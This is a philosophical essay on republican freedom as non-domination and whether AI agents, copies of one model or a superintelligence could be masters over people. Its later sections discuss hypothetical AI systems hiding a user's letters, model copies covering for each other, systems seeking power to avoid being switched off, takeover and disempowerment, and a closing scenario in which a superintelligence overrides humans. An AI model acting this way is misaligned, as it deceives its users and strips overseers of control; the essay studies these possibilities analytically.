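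Other feminist philosophers have noticed a serious problem with her solution. It implies that a woman who avoids her husband's violence by charming him, or by keeping out of his way, is not dominated as long as this works. A better approach is to reconsider what a carer is able to do. She is physically able to hurt her patient, but in a country with effective laws against abuse she can't do so without serious risk to herself. The state can give patients this protection without making anyone weaker, and laws against fraud protect gullible people in a similar way. Pettit accepts that without such laws even loving parents would dominate their children.

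Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, make this reply more precise with a simple model from game theory. In the model, *v* is how much one person wants to stop another from doing something, and *c* is how much the first person stands to lose by intervening. The first person intervenes when *v* is greater than *c*. If *c* is low, a little greed or bad temper is enough. The law raises *c*. When the penalty for holding a housemate captive is a long prison sentence, only someone deranged would still think it worthwhile, and Ingham and Lovett say we can usually ignore the possibility that a housemate has such preferences. They reject what they call strong republicanism, which doesn't allow us to ignore any possible preference, because it would make every housemate a master.

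In the model, a kind character lowers *v* and a good law raises *c*. Either can prevent interference, but republicans count only the law as a protection of freedom. They reason that a change of heart can undo the effect of kindness but not the effect of a penalty. Yet a housemate who became deranged enough would not care about the penalty either, and we ignore that possibility. A critic may ask why we shouldn't also ignore a kind man's change of heart if it is just as improbable. The best answer is probably that people do become angry, greedy or bored without going mad, and a slave owner could act on such a feeling without being penalized. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but drawing it takes judgment and brings back the question of what kinds of motive an agent might plausibly come to have.

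Ian Shapiro offers a different kind of counterexample. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he only ever beats up Black children. If unchecked power were all that mattered, he would dominate the white children just as much as the Black children, which sounds wrong. Similarly, Senator Joseph McCarthy had the same power over right-wing Americans in the 1950s as over left-wing ones, who had far more reason to fear him.

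Republicans can answer that the bully dominates all the children and that the Black children have further complaints. Pettit distinguishes a worry about someone's power to interfere, which doesn't depend on how likely he is to use it, from a worry about how likely he is to interfere. The white children have the first worry, while the Black children have both and also suffer the beatings and the racism behind them. The white children are also less safe than they look, because one who stood up for a victim might quickly find that his own safety had depended on the bully's approval. So Shapiro shows that an agent's dispositions make a large difference to how badly off people are, but not that people are free if those dispositions favor them.

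Dorothea Gädeke draws a stronger conclusion from such cases. She imagines a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. For the moment the robber has unchecked power over his victim, but it would be strange to call him the dominator when law and custom still treat him as property. Gädeke concludes that power dominates only when a society's norms support it. That would explain why the Black children's position is worse than that of their white classmates. But it would also mean that an ordinary mugger never dominates anyone. Pettit, who thinks a passing opportunity can be enough for domination, has some reason to resist this conclusion, since someone alone with an armed stranger is at his mercy whatever society thinks of either of them.

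### Whether everyone else is a master

For any person at any moment, some group of other people could stop her from doing what she wants if they acted together. Dowding calls this the coalition problem. If the existence of such a group is enough for domination, nobody has ever been free, and a complaint that applies to everyone in every society is not much use in politics.

Simpson developed this into an argument that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could do it alone. In the first version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two are too kind to join in. The slave is at the mercy of the two kind masters, because either could change his mind and join the eager one. In the second version, all three are kind. The slave is safer than before, but Simpson argues that he is no freer, since he still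 does as he likes only because they jointly allow it, and he still has reason to stay in their favour. The only change is in one master's attitude, and republicans deny that a master's attitude can make a slave free.

In Simpson's example, a young Dalit, a member of the group that Hindu caste rules once treated as "untouchable", draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker. If an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him, he is certainly dominated. Now suppose that all the villagers have come to reject caste, and the Brahmin no longer thinks of attacking him. Simpson says that republicans must still call the Dalit unfree, because only the villagers' own convictions restrain them. Anyone who lives among other people is in the same position, including kings and generals.

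Republicans can't consistently deny that unorganized groups have powers, because their own account relies on such a power. In that account, citizens keep the state from dominating them by being ready to resist it, and no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson compares them to vacationers on a beach who could form a human chain to save a swimmer. The vacationers have the power to save him even before they link arms. If citizens have a joint power of this kind, Simpson argues, then the three masters have one too, and the citizens together have one over any single citizen.

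Lovett and Pettit answer that wanting the same thing does not give people the ability to do it together. A woman jogs through a park every evening, and two men who live nearby would each like to attack her, but neither could manage it alone. As long as neither knows about the other, they can't attack her as a team. Each would have to know of the other's wish and know that the other knew of his, and they would need a plan they could both expect to follow. It would also be dangerous for either man to sound out strangers about a mugging. Random pairs of neighbors normally don't meet these conditions, though groups of artificial agents might meet them more easily.

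A group can have joint power over someone without ever meeting to plan it. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer entering a café full of white customers in the American South of the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white customers tells him to get out, the rest will back that person up. They dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace. In a healthy democracy, people who protest against an abuse of power can expect similar support, so citizens can have joint power over the state without having it over each individual.

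In his 2026 paper Pettit makes this reply more general. Interference is possible *for* an agent that already exists and could interfere with you if it wanted. It may also be possible *that* an agent with such power will come to exist, or that an existing agent will acquire it. Only the first is domination. A man standing behind you with a loaded gun has power over you now, whereas a man who might buy a gun next year does not, although you may have good reason to worry about him. The second possibility matters only to the extent that it is probable, while the first is objectionable even if the man will almost certainly never shoot.

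Pettit is responding to Niko Kolodny, who thinks the real complaint is about being ranked below someone else and accuses republicans of objecting to things that happen only in imaginary worlds. The distinction answers that charge well, because someone's power over you is a fact about the actual world, even though describing it means saying what would happen if they chose to use it.

It also suggests an answer to the Dalit example. In the old village, an angry Brahmin could expect others to join him. In the reformed village he can't, and his neighbors' convictions are an outside obstacle that no change in his own wishes would remove. The villagers might all return to their old beliefs, but that possibility means only that a dominating group could form again.

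Kolodny also argues that if the people can restrain the state, they can set it on anyone they like by lifting the restraint. Pettit replies that a group can have a plan for doing something without having one for doing the opposite. Drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan that would let them jointly attack cyclists.

Kolodny's objection about ignorance is harder to dismiss. If a group fails to dominate someone only because its members haven't realized what they could do together, their ignorance hardly seems like the outside check that republicans demand. Pettit says this is irrelevant, and that if the group is likely to realize it, domination is likely to begin but has not yet begun. But a slave whose masters haven't yet noticed that they could overpower him is not much more secure than a slave who depends on his masters' kindness.

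Lovett and Pettit also concede that if the three masters could easily start to coordinate, the slave may have good reason to fear them and defer to them before they dominate him. This weakens one support for the republican claim, because a person can then have reason to flatter people who do not dominate her. The reply to Simpson still shows that we are not all one another's slaves, but it is less successful in showing that domination begins at a definite point.

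### Less freedom, or freedom worth less

Boccacci proposes a way to settle the dispute between Pettit and the defenders of non-interference. He accepts that domination often reduces the amount of freedom people have, for the reasons Carter and Kramer give. Where it doesn't, he thinks domination can still reduce the value of their freedom, and that republicans have mistaken this loss of value for a loss of freedom.

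One way freedom loses value is by becoming harder to plan with. Boccacci imagines a slave who can have lunch now and coffee later, or coffee now and lunch later. Lunch is worth 5 to her now and 10 later, and coffee is worth 7 now and 15 later. If she gets both, she should have lunch first, for a total of 20 instead of 17. But her master may call for her before she gets to the second item. If the probability that she will still be free by then is *p*, lunch first is worth 5 + 15*p* on average and coffee first is worth 7 + 10*p*, so she should start with coffee when *p* is below 0.4. If she can't tell what *p* is, she may choose the wrong order. Boccacci grants that a slave with long experience may learn to predict her master, which would reduce this loss.

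Freedom also helps people think for themselves and respect themselves, and domination can prevent this. A slave whose master would let her practice any religion may still adopt his, out of fear or admiration. Boccacci also argues that people value a wide choice for its own sake, because they decide which options to turn down, and that this value disappears when a master has widened the choice as a favor. This is less convincing, since a restaurant's owner also decides what goes on the menu and diners don't seem to value the choice less for it, though they can eat somewhere else.

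This approach has the advantage of distinguishing between kinds of domination. A worker whose boss can fire her without warning can't easily plan ahead. A woman who knows that her husband is violent whenever he has been drinking may be able to plan around it, but she loses far more in other ways. Boccacci complains that republicans would simply call both unfree. This is a little unfair to Pettit, for whom domination comes in degrees, but a single scale of domination would not show what each woman has lost.

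Boccacci's argument about status comes closest to the republican view. Basic liberties are valuable partly because having them helps to make someone a free citizen. A slave whose master lets her speak and worship as she pleases can use these liberties, but they are worth less to her than to a free citizen because she lacks that status. She would suffer this loss whatever her mood or plans, even if she never thought about her master's power, because the power itself denies her that status.

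That makes it hard for Boccacci to agree with Kramer about the giant, as he wants to. He says she has none of a master's bad effects. But if unchecked power is enough to deny someone the status of a free citizen, he needs to explain why the giant's power doesn't deny it to the villagers. He could say that the law backs a master's power but not hers, but then he would have to say the same about Tania and the elevator.

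In Boccacci's terms, the people under Agent A have more freedom than the people under Office B, but their freedom is worth less. Pettit would say that the people under A are less free. Both descriptions imply that something is wrong despite A's good record, and that making A even less likely to interfere would not fix it as long as A's power remained unchecked.

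## Whether an artificial agent can dominate, and who the master would be

Suppose one village lies below a dam whose operator could flood it at will, and another lies beside a wild river that floods every few years. The river may do more damage than the operator ever will, but only the village below the dam has a master. Its people farm with the operator's permission and have reason to keep him happy, while the people by the river have no one whose favor could prevent a flood.

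Republicans hold that only agents can dominate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, domination is a complaint against other people, and we speak metaphorically when we say that the weather or a disease dominates us. The weather can disrupt our plans, but it has no awareness of doing so and no wishes that could turn against anyone. People can make a natural danger worse, for example by refusing to pay for flood defenses, but the complaint is then against those people rather than the river.

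It is unclear whether the household agent is more like the dam operator or the river. If it is like the river, the woman whose letters it could hide faces a risk, perhaps a large one, but the agent is not her master. Someone else might be her master, such as the company that built the agent.

### What makes something an agent

In his 2026 draft, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. The system may sometimes fail, and it doesn't need a brain or a body. Pettit applies this definition to groups as well as individuals.

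Pettit then distinguishes plan-making agents from plan-taking agents, which only follow plans. He calls a town council that wants to keep people safe a plan-making agent, since it can look at any new danger, on the roads or in the schools, and work out what to do about it. The lifeguards it hires for the beach are a plan-taking agent, with ready-made plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer who has a cramp or is drifting toward the rocks in a current.

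Both a council and a team of lifeguards can dominate. The council would do so if it were free to discriminate against one neighborhood, and the lifeguards would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. In earlier work, Pettit assumed that a will has to operate across an open range of circumstances, so he denied that a plan-taking team like the lifeguards had one. He sets that assumption aside in the draft. This matters for machines because much software only follows ready-made plans and could never have been a master on his earlier view.

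A dominator must also be aware of its power. A man might buy a house without knowing that a valve in the cellar can cut off his neighbor's water. He then has what Pettit calls a material power to interfere, but he can't use it at will until he finds out about the valve.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett holds that only something with a general ability to act intentionally, on the basis of its beliefs and desires, can dominate or be dominated. This requirement may be harder to satisfy than Pettit's definition of agency, because a belief can usually combine with many different desires. If I believe it is raining, I may take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or put out a bucket, depending on what I want. A device whose readings can trigger only one response has representations of a sort, but they probably don't count as beliefs.

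### Whether a master must be conscious

None of these conditions mentions consciousness. The closest is awareness of one's power, since people usually use the word "aware" of beings with an inner life. But Pettit requires awareness for a practical reason, which is that someone who doesn't know about a valve can't turn it when he wants to. An agent meets that need if it has the information and can act on it, and a machine might be able to do this whether or not it has experiences.

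The examples of states and companies support this reading. Republicans have always held that a state can dominate people, and hardly anyone thinks that a state has experiences of its own. One could reply that its officials do, and that the state is aware of its power only through them. But sometimes no single person knows all the relevant facts. An employee in one department of a bank may know that a customer has missed a payment, while an employee in another knows that a missed payment allows the bank to call in her loan. If the bank's procedures bring these facts together, it can call in the loan when it likes, even if no employee realizes that the bank has this power over the customer.

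Resentment provides a better argument that a dominator must be conscious. Victims of domination typically have reason to resent whoever dominates them, and it seems odd to resent a thing that has no inner life. Yet people resent institutions and don't seem mistaken to do so. Even if resentment toward a machine would be misplaced, someone who depended on it could still have reason to humor it. The woman might word her requests carefully because the agent handles her affairs better when she does, and republicans object to that kind of dependence whether or not she ought to resent the agent.

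Lovett's condition leaves more room for doubt, because some philosophers think that only conscious beings can have beliefs and desires. Others hold that any state that guides action as a belief does is a belief. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, writing in 2022 about government by algorithm, argued that algorithms have no wills and so cannot dominate. They thought that algorithms could even reduce domination, by leaving officials less discretion and by removing the effects of hunger, pride and bad moods. Their argument is plausible for a fixed formula that calculates pensions, but less so for a system that can read an unfamiliar letter, predict what its owner would do about it and choose what to tell her.

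It seems best to define a master without requiring consciousness, since the person subject to a power has the same reason for concern whether or not the thing that can use it at will is conscious. If a master must be conscious, an unconscious machine could still be a means of domination, but the master would have to be someone else.

### Four machines

An ordinary thermostat meets Pettit's definition of an agent on a generous reading. It keeps a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and sunny afternoons, and the bend of a metal strip represents the temperature. Its two ready-made plans are to turn the heating on and to turn it off. But it can't dominate anyone, because it has no representation of the people in the room or of their choices and so can't knowingly make those choices worse. It also fails Lovett's condition, since its readings can only switch the heating on or off. A landlord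 who can lock the thermostat at 12 degrees in January may well dominate his tenants, but the master would be the landlord rather than the thermostat.

A recommender system, which selects the videos, products or job advertisements people see, comes closer. It pursues a goal, such as getting clicks, using detailed representations of what each person is likely to click on. It can also have the effect of an interference, because someone who never sees a job advertisement can't apply for the job. But a typical recommender system ranks the advertisement lower because it predicts that she won't click, and it doesn't represent the fact that she now has fewer jobs to choose from. It therefore has at most a material power and does not dominate her.

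The company that runs the recommender, by contrast, knows that it can change what people see, and it doesn't need to know what any particular person saw. Whether it dominates its users depends on what checks it faces and which choices are at stake, since power over someone's chances of finding work matters more than power over what music she hears. But John Danaher has argued that algorithmic steering of many everyday decisions could add up to serious domination, even if each decision is trivial.

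The household agent has a much better claim to be a master. Suppose it runs on a current AI model and can handle letters nobody planned for, such as a notice that the woman's insurer has merged with another company and canceled part of her cover. It is then a plan-making agent. To do its job, it has to represent what she wants, what her options are and what she would do if she knew about them. That is most of what it would need to recognize that it could mislead her.

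It is harder to establish that the agent is aware of its power. If someone asked whether it could keep a letter from her, it would probably say yes, but a language model can produce a true sentence about its abilities without that information influencing what it does. Its plans would be better evidence. If it handled a letter differently depending on whether she would see a paper copy anyway, it would be using information about its power over what she knows.

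The agent has to interpret its instructions, which weakens the objection that it has no will of its own because it only does what she and its developer have told it to do. If she tells it to keep her costs down and not to bother her with junk, it has to decide whether an offer from an unknown insurer is junk, and therefore whether she sees it. So the household agent can dominate her if it meets the awareness condition and she has no control over how it uses its discretion. This verdict is less certain than it would be for a human secretary, because it is less clear that the agent has beliefs and desires.

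A superintelligence might not be an agent. The word describes how well a system performs cognitive tasks, and in principle a system could answer questions brilliantly without pursuing any goals. The potential master would then be whoever controlled access to it. But a superintelligence that pursued goals among people would have to understand them well enough to plan around them, and it would almost certainly notice that it could worsen their choices. It would therefore meet the conditions for agency and awareness more clearly than the household agent does. It would still need some means of interfering, such as access to people's money, and it would have little power over people who never dealt with it or with anything it controlled. With such access and no effective check, it could dominate people as fully as any human master.

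### The agent, its developer or both

Even if the household agent can be a master, it may not be the only one. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) calls the companies that develop and deploy AI systems "shapers" and argues that they dominate the people the systems affect. The shapers make the important decisions, and the systems are so hard to explain that it is difficult to hold anyone accountable for a bad result. Laws and markets also strengthen the companies and make them harder to challenge.

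Maas says that calling a technology dominating is shorthand, because people build and use every system in a particular social setting. But in the same work she says that an algorithmic system, unlike a tree or a mountain, can be an agent because its state changes depending on whom it is dealing with. That test is too easy to pass, since an automatic door also behaves differently when someone approaches it. In a short companion paper, *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025), Maas locates the relation of arbitrary power between the AI system and the person subject to it. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the last one is also shorthand.

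Two imaginary cases help to separate the developer's power from the agent's. In the first, the developer goes bankrupt, but the agent keeps running on a computer in the woman's cupboard. If it can still hide letters at its own discretion, its power over her doesn't depend on the company. In the second, the company replaces the agent with a simple program that forwards every letter, but the company can rewrite the program remotely whenever it likes. The program can't be a master, but she still gets her mail only as long as the company lets her.

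Ordinarily she faces both powers. In this one respect, her position is like that of a slave whose owner lives abroad and leaves an overseer in charge. The overseer can punish the slave on his own initiative, and the owner can order him to do so or replace him with someone worse.

A developer that monitors its agent closely may prevent many abuses, just as the owner's authority over the overseer may do the slave some good. But the woman doesn't control the developer any more than the slave controls the owner. The developer's ability to correct the agent, or even to edit its motives, is one more power that the developer can use as it likes. Sparks and Jayaram accept a version of this point, although they deny that algorithms can dominate. According to Hamilton, they hold that when a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials.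 Otherwise the algorithm may simply pass on its creators' will.

Other people can hold power over the woman through the same agent. An insurer might give it away to customers and write its standing instructions, or a thief might steal its password. Who holds the power matters because a remedy for one master may do nothing about another. Switching to another agent from the same company would leave the company's power intact. A law that let her overrule the company would not help if the agent could hide a letter without the company or anyone else noticing.

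### Many copies of one model

The household agent is probably not the only copy of its model. A developer can run thousands of copies, and one may be working for the woman's bank while another sorts her mail. A group can dominate someone whom none of its members could dominate alone, but republicans have to say which groups count. If every possible group counted, each person would be dominated by everyone else together.

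Lovett answers that a merely possible team doesn't dominate, but a latent team can. A latent team is a group of agents who have solved, or are about to solve, the coordination problems involved in acting together. The white customers in Lovett and Pettit's café were a latent team, because each could count on the rest. Students could drive their professor out of the room if they all rose at once, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they are normally only a possible team, because no student has reason to expect the others to join in.

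Copies of one model have an advantage over the students, because each copy might predict what another would do by working out what it would do itself in the same situation. The two men who would each like to attack the jogger can't act together while neither knows what the other wants, but copies might be able to work out what the others want without meeting.

But copies can be alike without sharing an aim. Two copies of a greedy man would each want the last slice of cake for himself. Similarly, the copy that works for an insurer may try to raise the woman's premium while her own copy tries to lower it. To act together, the copies would also have to know that they were dealing with copies of themselves and have a plan that each could expect the other to follow.

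Whether the copies could coordinate on such a plan would depend largely on where they work. Copies that share a task and can leave each other messages could agree on it, but copies in separate homes and offices, with different instructions and perhaps no way to communicate, would have to guess at it.

Copies of one model are therefore not a latent team just because they are copies, but they would become one if they shared an aim that their separate instructions did not override and each could expect the others to act on it. This would be worse for the woman than having a single unchecked agent, because she would lose ways of catching her agent out. At the moment she might learn about a hidden offer by asking her bank, but asking wouldn't help if the bank's copy would cover for hers.

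Two other arrangements could give many copies joint power without any agreement among them. The developer could change them all with one update, which would make the developer the master and the copies its instruments. Or the copies might share a memory and a single goal, in which case it would be more natural to count them as one agent present in many places.

### Structures without a master

The white customers in the café could rely on one another partly because they shared a view of who belonged there. Some republicans conclude that norms, laws and markets can themselves dominate people, even when no particular person is the master.

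Alex Gourevitch finds this idea among American labor reformers of the nineteenth century. One of them wrote that the worker "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master", because a few people owned all the land and tools. Someone still looking for work has no boss yet, but if she can't earn a living without one, she already isn't free to refuse, and no particular boss is the cause. A similar problem would arise if clinics and insurers came to deal only with artificial agents, because the woman could dismiss any agent she disliked but couldn't manage without one.

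William Clare Roberts finds a related argument in Marx that even producers are subject to the market. They must make whatever is most profitable, regardless of what they think is worth making, or competitors will drive them out. Responding with something better or cheaper only adds to the pressure on everyone else. A developer that would prefer not to take commissions from insurers might be in this position if its rivals used commissions to lower their prices. It would still have power over the woman, but it might have little choice about how to use it.

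Workers managed by an algorithm seem to have a master in the usual sense, namely the firm that chose the software. The economist Yanis Varoufakis describes "algo-bosses" in warehouses and delivery firms that assign work and penalize workers who miss their targets by cutting their hours or even dismissing them. These workers usually have no way to contest the decisions, but the firm can presumably change the targets or switch the software off. Management by algorithm would be a better example of domination without a master if the firm could no longer do either.

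Gädeke holds that power dominates only when a society's norms support it, and adds that those norms can dominate even someone who has avoided every individual master. By her standard, a household agent that could secretly hide an old woman's letters might not dominate her, any more than a mugger with a passing opportunity would. The agent would be closer to a master if banks and courts routinely believed its records over her memory. Whether they do is useful to check, because it would make her complaint much harder to press. But the woman depends on the agent's discretion in both cases, so such norms are better treated as making domination worse and more lasting than as a condition for it.

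Maas also gives a structural account. She argues that AI does more than deepen the existing domination of groups such as women and ethnic minorities, because a system like ChatGPT can also disrupt the work of people outside such groups. She traces the problem to an economic order that lets companies release new technology before anyone has regulated it. On her account, potential successful innovators dominate everyone in a modern digital society.

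A potential innovator, however, may not exist yet. In Pettit's terms, such a company could gain power over people, but no actual company can use that power yet. Maas could reply that the lax rules already leave everyone exposed. They do, but this shows only that new masters can easily arise. People may already have masters, but that doesn't make every future inventor one of them.

Republicans usually reply to all these accounts that structures make domination possible but only agents dominate. Lovett imagines an island where a few masters hold many slaves, until the masters repent and sail away. The people they leave behind may be hungry and poor, but nobody dominates them any longer. The example is persuasive as long as the masters are gone for good. If any newcomer could claim the islanders under the old laws, they would be far from secure, and someone who wanted to protect them would start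 by changing the laws.

This makes the dispute less important in practice. Pettit allows that people can have a just complaint even when nobody meant to harm them. If a new technology makes hard-earned skills worthless, there may be nobody to blame, but the people who lose their living can still complain to a state that could help them and doesn't. The woman would be in the same position if she couldn't see a doctor without an artificial agent to book the appointment. She might have no master until she chose an agent, but she could reasonably ask her government why clinics weren't required to answer the telephone.

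## The argument that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's theory to argue that a friendly superintelligence would make people its slaves even if it never harmed anyone. This was in effect a reply to the idea that people could live happily as the pets of a kind machine. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, remarked in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might one day decide to keep them as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, welcomed the prospect in 2015, saying "We want to be the family pet".

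A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. Many people who fear that such a system might kill everyone hope that engineers can make it friendly, meaning well disposed toward people even if some of its goals differ from theirs. Sparrow objects that friendliness would not protect people's freedom, which depends on what the system could do, regardless of what it is inclined to do.

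Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why it matters so much whether Sparrow is right. If life as a pet is the best that superintelligence could offer, and that life is bad, people can decide against building one without knowing how likely the worse outcomes are. Luck compares this to flying. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they normally arrive safely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrifying days, they could decide to stay at home without working out the odds of a crash. As Luck notes, the argument assumes that the alternatives aren't worse still. A country that refuses to build a superintelligence may end up living under somebody else's.

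### The premises

Luck sets out Sparrow's reasoning in numbered steps, which come down to four premises:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want to have a master.
3. If they should not want a master, they should not want there to be anything that can interfere in their choices at will and outside their control.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in their choices in that way.

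It follows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The second premise relies on the republican definition of freedom, so Carter and Kramer would dispute it, but anyone persuaded by the kindly master example should accept it.

The third premise is too strong. I can want to stay out of prison without wishing there were no prison guards. Kramer's giant could have subjugated her village, but the villagers' complaint, if they had one, was about being within her reach, and a reliable barrier would have resolved it. So the premise holds only for things that have power over people just by existing. Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would have such power, because he accepts the view of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the subject, that it could outwit anyone who tried to limit it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

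The comparison with pets makes the argument vivid, but it brings in details the argument doesn't need. Owners buy and sell their pets, breed them for their looks and have them put down. A dog also can't take part in making laws, so having an owner doesn't obviously deprive it of a standing it could otherwise have had, whereas people plainly do have that standing to lose. The comparison is more useful for showing that being content is different from being free. A well-fed cat with the run of the house may want nothing more, but nobody takes this as evidence that it is free. Pettit makes the same point with a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes but still holds the reins.

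### A master who asks first

Perhaps a friendly superintelligence would find out what people wanted and then do it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that work roughly like this. Such a system would be more like a civil service than a king, since people would choose the ends and it would only find the best means.

Sparrow answers that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to listen to reasons and justify what it does in terms its citizens can accept. It must also be a hostage, in that citizens who are not convinced can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence that consulted everybody would meet the first condition but not the second, because people could do nothing if it stopped listening.

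Andrea controls what Bob does with the key to her drinks cupboard, so she doesn't depend on his willingness to heed her wishes. If a superintelligence merely consulted people, they would have no such control over it and could only hope that it heeded theirs.

Overthrow may be too dramatic a test, however. No single citizen can overthrow a government, and most people who sue their bank couldn't defeat it by force. But they can turn to somebody else, such as a court, whose orders the bank can't safely ignore. Sparrow could accept this amendment without giving up the conclusion, because a superintelligence that could defeat a revolution could presumably also ignore a court. But under the amended test, a defender of friendly superintelligence would only need to find an outside body that could reliably reverse the system's decisions, even if ordinary people could never defeat the system themselves.

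Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a reason to think such a body would be hard to find. The usual republican remedy for domination is to narrow an institution's mandate or replace its officials. This works on a central bank because legislators, with help from their own economists, can judge how well the bank has done. Rost argues that when the power comes from the gap in ability itself, there is no particular institution to reform. He thinks this holds even for a system that is faithfully trying to carry out a limited mandate. But he doesn't think it settles the matter in Sparrow's favor, because Pettit developed his theory for people of roughly similar abilities, and nobody has yet worked out what it would mean to contest the decisions of a system far more intelligent than anyone who might object to them.

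### Whether intelligence brings power

Someone can be very clever and still be locked in a prison, so the fourth premise needs an argument that links intelligence to power over people. Bales shows in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that this link is easy to get wrong because "power" has two senses. Power-to is the ability to do a wide range of things, and power-over is the ability to make other people do what they otherwise wouldn't. One party can have power over another only if the other is subject to it, but one party can gain power-to without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and her healthy patients can also do more than they could before.

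The best-known argument that advanced AI would seek power is about power-to. Money, energy and technology are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals will tend to acquire them. It doesn't follow that people will lose power, but Bales describes two ways they could. An AI system might seek power over people because it could use their labor, or because they might otherwise switch it off. It might instead take resources that people need, or change the world in ways that leave them worse off, without giving anyone an order.

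Bales also distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment:

- Domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives for themselves.
- Disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization.

If people kept most of the Earth while AI systems took the rest of the galaxy, human life might go on much as before, but humanity would have no say in nearly everything that happened.

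Bales doubts the more extreme predictions, partly because they usually require AI systems with very broad goals. Governing the world could help a system that aims to make as much money as possible forever, but it would be of little use to one that has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute. Bales also argues that power over people is worth having only within a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A system that is too weak can't get it, and one that is strong enough may not benefit from human labor or be threatened by human anger. Even inside the zone, trade might take less effort than force.

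These doubts mostly concern whether AI systems would use power over people, and Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on that. Suppose a system is so far above the Goldilocks zone that it pays no attention to anybody. People would be safe from it for as long as they didn't interest it, so they would be in the same position as the kindly master's slave, except that they would depend on indifference instead of kindness. If a system instead trades with people because they could impose losses on it if it used force, something outside its own wishes restrains it, and people are freer to that extent. In Ingham and Lovett's terms, they have raised the cost of interfering. But this kind of deterrence requires each side to be able to hurt the other, and it becomes less effective as one side pulls ahead.

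Bales largely agrees with Sparrow about mere capacity, but with an important condition. The case is fairly clear if AI systems become capable and numerous enough, people hand them control of crucial military and economic systems, and they use that control to gain wealth and political power. This scenario depends heavily on people handing over control. Intelligence may help a system gain such positions, for example by persuading people, but its capacity to interfere with everyone would come from the positions.

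Position already gives much less intelligent systems influence over people's behavior. Hamilton gives the example of a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring, who has to use a private browsing window in case advertisements for rings appear on his devices and spoil the surprise. He changes his behavior to suit a system that can't hold a conversation, because it sits between him and everything he looks at online.

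Evidence from 2026 also suggests that an AI system's influence depends on its position. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters once they had to write at human speed and length, and Salvi and colleagues' chatbots steered most shoppers only when someone had instructed the chatbots to. So current systems can have more influence than a skilled human, but the people who set the terms of the conversation can still remove much of that influence. These were short text conversations, so we can learn little from them about systems that run payrolls or power grids. Rost notes that people can already inspect what a large language model writes but can't fully trace how the model produced it, a small version of the difficulty he expects with superintelligence.

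Bales raises another possibility that Sparrow's argument doesn't address. If there were many advanced systems and none could defeat all the others, people might ally with some of them and so not have to restrain a superintelligence alone. But if those allies helped only because they wanted to, people would be in the position of Simpson's slave, whose safety depends on two of his three masters staying kind.

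The fourth premise therefore holds for a superintelligence that has wide access to the things people depend on and faces no effective check from people or other systems. Sparrow's opponents usually grant all of this, since people who hope for a friendly superintelligence normally hope it will run many things well.

### The same argument about God

Luck accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, then applies the same reasoning to God. If God exists, God can interfere in anyone's choices at will, and nobody controls whether God does so. Sparrow's reasoning therefore implies that people should not want God to exist.

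This argument is about what to hope for, so it applies to believers and atheists alike. Luck calls people who want God to exist pro-theists, and people who want God not to exist anti-theists. Many people who don't believe in God would be pleased to learn they were wrong. If they also accept Sparrow's argument, they have to explain why they would welcome a good God but not a good machine.

Luck's main defense of bringing God into the discussion is that philosophers of religion have had well over a thousand years of practice at reasoning about an agent far more powerful and knowledgeable than themselves. He also finds a hint of the comparison in Pettit, who wondered in his 1997 book whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he described. Luck admits that Pettit may only have meant that people are fallible.

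The answer could depend on which God is in question. In the Bible, Job loses his children in a test he never agreed to, and a God who allows that looks like a master by any definition. Using this God would make Luck's argument too easy, so he adopts the philosopher Richard Swinburne's more abstract conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a God must also be perfectly good, because an all-knowing being would know which action was best and a perfectly free one would have no irrational impulse to do anything else. But Luck's argument works for any God who is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly superintelligence, including one who could intervene in the world but never does.

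Luck then argues that Sparrow's points about the machine also apply to God. God's goodness doesn't change this, because Sparrow says that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. God might ask people's opinion before flooding the world, but they could not remove God from power if they objected. Sparrow's remarks about hardwired motives and about looking a superior in the eye apply too. So a pro-theist can't avoid the conclusion by claiming that God has a harmless kind of power, and has to reject one of the premises.

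### Two futures

Luck rejects the first premise. He agrees that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and so make them less free, but he denies that this must be bad overall.

He supports this with two imaginary futures. In both, people build a friendly superintelligence and use it to develop technologies that transform human life. Despite the system's efforts, the technologies make people decadent. Afraid that aliens might threaten their luxuries, they decide to attack any civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the system cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the second, the system can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it prevents the attack.

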